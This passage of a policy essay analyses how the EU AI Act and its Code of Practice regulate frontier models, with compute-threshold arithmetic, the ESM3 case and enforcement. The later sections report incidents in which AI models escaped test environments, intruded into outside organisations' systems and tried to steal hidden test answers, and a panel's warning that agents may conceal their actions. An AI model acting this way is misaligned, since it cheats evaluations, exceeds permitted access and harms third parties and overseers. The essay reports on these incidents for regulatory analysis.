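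Rights groups could have drawn on the Bletchley Declaration, which lists human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the issues to address. CDT came close to making the connection when it cited the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at the summit and which treats privacy as a systemic risk. Still, the signatories gave their gravest warning about deliberate misuse and loss of control of frontier AI. The Code's four compulsory risks follow that emphasis but cover less than the full declaration.

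### Innovation and overreach

France, Germany and Italy made nearly the opposite complaint in November 2023, when they asked for self-regulation. They argued that the risk came from the uses of AI. If so, a law that already regulated those uses did not need a second set of rules for the underlying models.

The companies behind this position were also worried about competition. In the law firm Taylor Wessing's (2023) summary of their objections, Mistral and Aleph Alpha argued that strict rules would slow European developers just as they were beginning to catch up with American companies, which were far ahead in computing power, money, data and talent. Aleph Alpha had just secured a funding commitment of 500 million dollars. The critics also described the tiers as "regulation within regulation" that endangered innovation and the Act's risk-based approach.

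One difficulty with the competition argument is that, as Taylor Wessing noted, the stricter tier would mainly affect the leading providers, most of which were not European. Hacker added that leaving models out of the law would shift the burden to the companies that build products on them, which would each have to correct the same fault. He cited an estimate that compliance would cost about 1% of total development costs, even for models trained with a tenth of the computation at the Act's threshold. That estimate predates the Code by a year and a half, so it cannot reflect everything the Code involves. But in 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute also put the costs of testing, monitoring and transparency at a small fraction of what companies spend on computing power to train such models. It added that the only European provider affected, presumably Mistral, had called the Act workable.

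Mistral joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act, but the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral later signed the Code.

On 18 July 2025, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the European Commission's AI Code of Practice, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". His main reasons were that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission's AI Code of Practice, Citing 'Overreach'* notes that he also pointed to a letter from more than 40 of Europe's largest businesses. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, however, told Reuters that he expected his company to sign and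 welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*.

The complaint about scope has some basis. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that the Act itself does not provide for the outside audits in the first draft of the code, which Recital 114 mentions only as an option. Industry bodies called the outside risk assessments in the third draft "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, but the experts kept outside evaluation as the norm in the final version.

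Meta objected to legal uncertainty when it refused to sign the Code. But Article 55 still binds the company, and refusing leaves it with less guidance than the signatories have about what the AI Office will accept.

In August 2026, Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the AI Office lacked capacity. He said it should align with the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms and not waste its energy on "niche concerns". In Bertuzzi's account, Voss does not specify which concerns are niche, and his point is about the regulator's priorities rather than the burden on companies. Since the platform law covers risks to fundamental rights, his advice might suit CDT better than Meta.

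The Act and the Code demand more than the Bletchley Declaration did, and industry critics could cite the declaration's call for a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. But the declaration also places more responsibility on developers of the most powerful systems, and the EU's heaviest duties fall on a small group of these developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported that the Code's drafters expected those provisions to be relevant to between five and 15 companies at any one time. Smaller signatories may also submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing.

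## Where the positions part: which models are covered and whether the rules bind

The duties in Article 55 apply only to models with systemic risk, and they achieve little unless the Commission can make companies comply. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics is about how many dangerous models the Act covers and whether anyone can enforce it in practice.

### How a model comes under the rules

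Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, lawmakers added a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

Developers often don't disclose that figure, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

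Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

- With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the result is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.
- With 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, it is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

This estimate covers only the main training run. The Act counts cumulative compute, which under Recital 111 includes later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The 70-billion-parameter model would therefore cross the threshold if its developer used another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it before release.

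Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies book computing power well in advance, so they will usually know before training ends. A company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but the Commission may reject the argument if the evidence is too weak.

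The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, number of users, and types of input and output. The company then has the same Article 55 duties as any other provider of a systemic-risk model (artificialintelligenceact.eu). It can ask for a reassessment after six months.

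The threshold covers far more models than the two the Commission named in December 2023. By June 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, had identified more than 30 models above it, and the total can only have grown since. The Commission can change the threshold, but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) still gave it as 10^25.

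A fixed compute threshold can fail in two ways. As companies train larger models, it covers some that are no longer close to the frontier, although lawmakers designed the duties for the most advanced models. And as training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given capability, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, as Hacker worried in 2023. The declaration's relative definition of frontier AI avoids both problems but is too vague to apply. To correct these errors, the Act lets companies contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate smaller models. Both remedies depend on the Commission's judgement of what a model can do, although the threshold was meant to reduce the need for such judgements.

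### The case of ESM3

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user gives the model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it predicts the rest. Such tools can help scientists develop vaccines, but they might also help someone develop a biological weapon.

Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that access to ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call this judgement subjective and acknowledge that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. They still argue that developers of such models should have to assess and reduce the risks, and conclude that the Act does not currently meaningfully require them to.

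Compute is only part of the reason, because the Commission can designate a model only if it is general-purpose, and the Act requires "significant generality" without defining it. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data would qualify, which favours including ESM3. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a narrower test of more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. ESM3 neither takes human language as input nor generates it. The guidelines also give models built specifically for physical systems as an example of what the rules leave out.

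The best argument for including ESM3 is that Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output the Commission should consider. Lawmakers evidently had biology in mind, but the wording also fits a language model that can process biological sequences, so it does not prove that they meant to cover a model that can do nothing else.

The compute figure is also inconsistent with the model's reported size and training data. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on a reported 771 billion tokens. The standard estimate from those numbers is only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The published figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest version falls short even of the 10^23 FLOP in the guidelines. That would weaken the paper's legal argument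 but strengthen its practical concern, because the version furthest from the threshold would also be the easiest to misuse. Anybody can download it, while the developer keeps the larger versions behind safety filters.

On this point the EU's systemic-risk rules cover less than the Bletchley Declaration, which extends to dangerous narrow systems.

If the Commission designated a biological model, that would show how far the rules reach, especially if the developer challenged the decision, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The most useful evidence about the threshold would be the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date. Researchers could compare that list with independent tests of dangerous capabilities to see whether it omits strong models or includes weak ones.

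### From duties to powers

Article 55 took effect in August 2025, but nobody could enforce it until 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press noted that week. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million.

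The AI Office's ability to make full use of these powers is less certain. The Commission said in 2025 that the Office had more than 125 staff, but they also support research and the use of AI in industry, so only some of them supervise models. The Scientific Panel adds expertise, though its members were still discussing the scope of their initial work at their meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026).

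The Commission also has a political reason for caution. Many of the companies with the most advanced models are American, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. A large fine could therefore lead to retaliation against European exporters that have nothing to do with AI. SaferAI, a French AI risk management non-profit, has instead called for early action. Waiting would also have a drawback, because companies will judge how seriously to take the duties partly by how the Commission handles its first cases.

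### The incidents of summer 2026

The first case arose before the powers had begun. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models. The models were trying to cheat on the test by obtaining its hidden answers, according to The Next Web. Anthropic then reported that Claude, its AI model, had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, and later disclosed a fourth incident.

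The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, studied the OpenAI incident. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said the incident combined three conditions researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

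The UN experts also give a more ordinary explanation for the incident, a lack of basic cybersecurity practices. People stopped the incident, and the experts do not predict a severe loss of control. But they warn that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions, so better-secured testing environments may not be enough for more capable models.

The Commission began in late August by asking more than 30 AI companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures, according to a Reuters report published by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). Some of these companies may not have models with systemic risk, since the Commission can ask for information before deciding whether a model poses such risk. The report also mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover, but that is the Act's limit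 for prohibited uses of AI.

On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, opened the special meeting of the EU's Scientific Panel. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (2026) reports that she mentioned loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and also at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

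OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to the Euronews report *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Scientific Panel contributed questions to the requests about the incidents. The European Commission asked both companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

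The governments at Bletchley only encouraged this kind of transparency. When the companies' voluntary disclosures fell short in 2026, the Act let a regulator require more and fine a company for a false or incomplete answer.

It has not yet led to a finding against either company. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a spokesperson had told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

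### Whether the Act covers testing

Both companies might argue that the Act did not apply to what happened. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Lawmakers had a good reason for this, since developers that faced the full rules for every experiment might run fewer experiments, including safety tests. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot act on incidents during testing.

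Other parts of the Act suggest the opposite. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. A provider may also have to notify the Commission about a model it is still training, and under Recital 114 it should evaluate the model before first release. Virkkunen told Reuters that the law covers a model's entire life cycle.

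One can reconcile these provisions by reading the early steps as conditions for releasing a model. A company that releases a model would then need to have dealt with the risks from its development, but a company that never releases it would have no obligations to the Commission under Article 55. This reading fits most of the text, but it would leave a gap, because a model could escape during development and cause harm before its developer decides whether to release it.

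The Commission has tried to close the gap without claiming authority over all testing. An official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This distinction is sensible but hard to find in the Act's text. The exemption ends when a company places a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a model that breaks out of a test has not been supplied to anyone.

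Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that exception also fits poorly. The Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its models to attack other organisations.

Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The alleged breach would then be the company's poor preparation, with the escape as evidence. The Commission would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applied to the model at the time.

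That would be much easier if the model was already on the market. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was Sol, which The Next Web called the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, it could not easily claim the test took place before release. Even if the company was testing a newer version, that might not help its case, since the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life. OpenAI would have a better defence for the second model if it was unreleased. The Commission would have to establish the same facts for each of the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents.

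The timing of the break-in at Hugging Face could cause another difficulty. OpenAI already had duties under Article 55 when it happened, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until later, on 2 August 2026. OpenAI could therefore contest a fine based on the break-in alone. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that the company's risk assessment or security remained inadequate after that date.

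The dispute matters for the comparison with Bletchley because developers can lose control of a model before they release it. Misuse normally requires access to a model, so rules that begin at release can address much of that danger. But a model can act against its developer's wishes inside the developer's own laboratory, where companies run their newest models first and may have removed safeguards to test what the models can do. The governments at Bletchley stated that "safety must be considered across the AI lifecycle". If the exemption covers everything before release, the Act leaves out the period in which the summer's incidents showed that control can fail. The Commission could still require better precautions for models already on sale, and companies would probably use many of the same precautions in their laboratories, but Article 55 would not require them to.

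The companies' replies should establish which models were on the EU market, when the incidents occurred and whether they affected anyone in the EU. If the models were on the market, the Commission may be able to find an infringement without resolving how far the exemption extends. A case about an unreleased model would require an answer to that question, and the Court of Justice would probably make the final decision. Whether the rules bind in practice will also depend on what the Commission does after any formal investigation opens, particularly whether it orders the companies to change how they contain their models, and on whether they comply.
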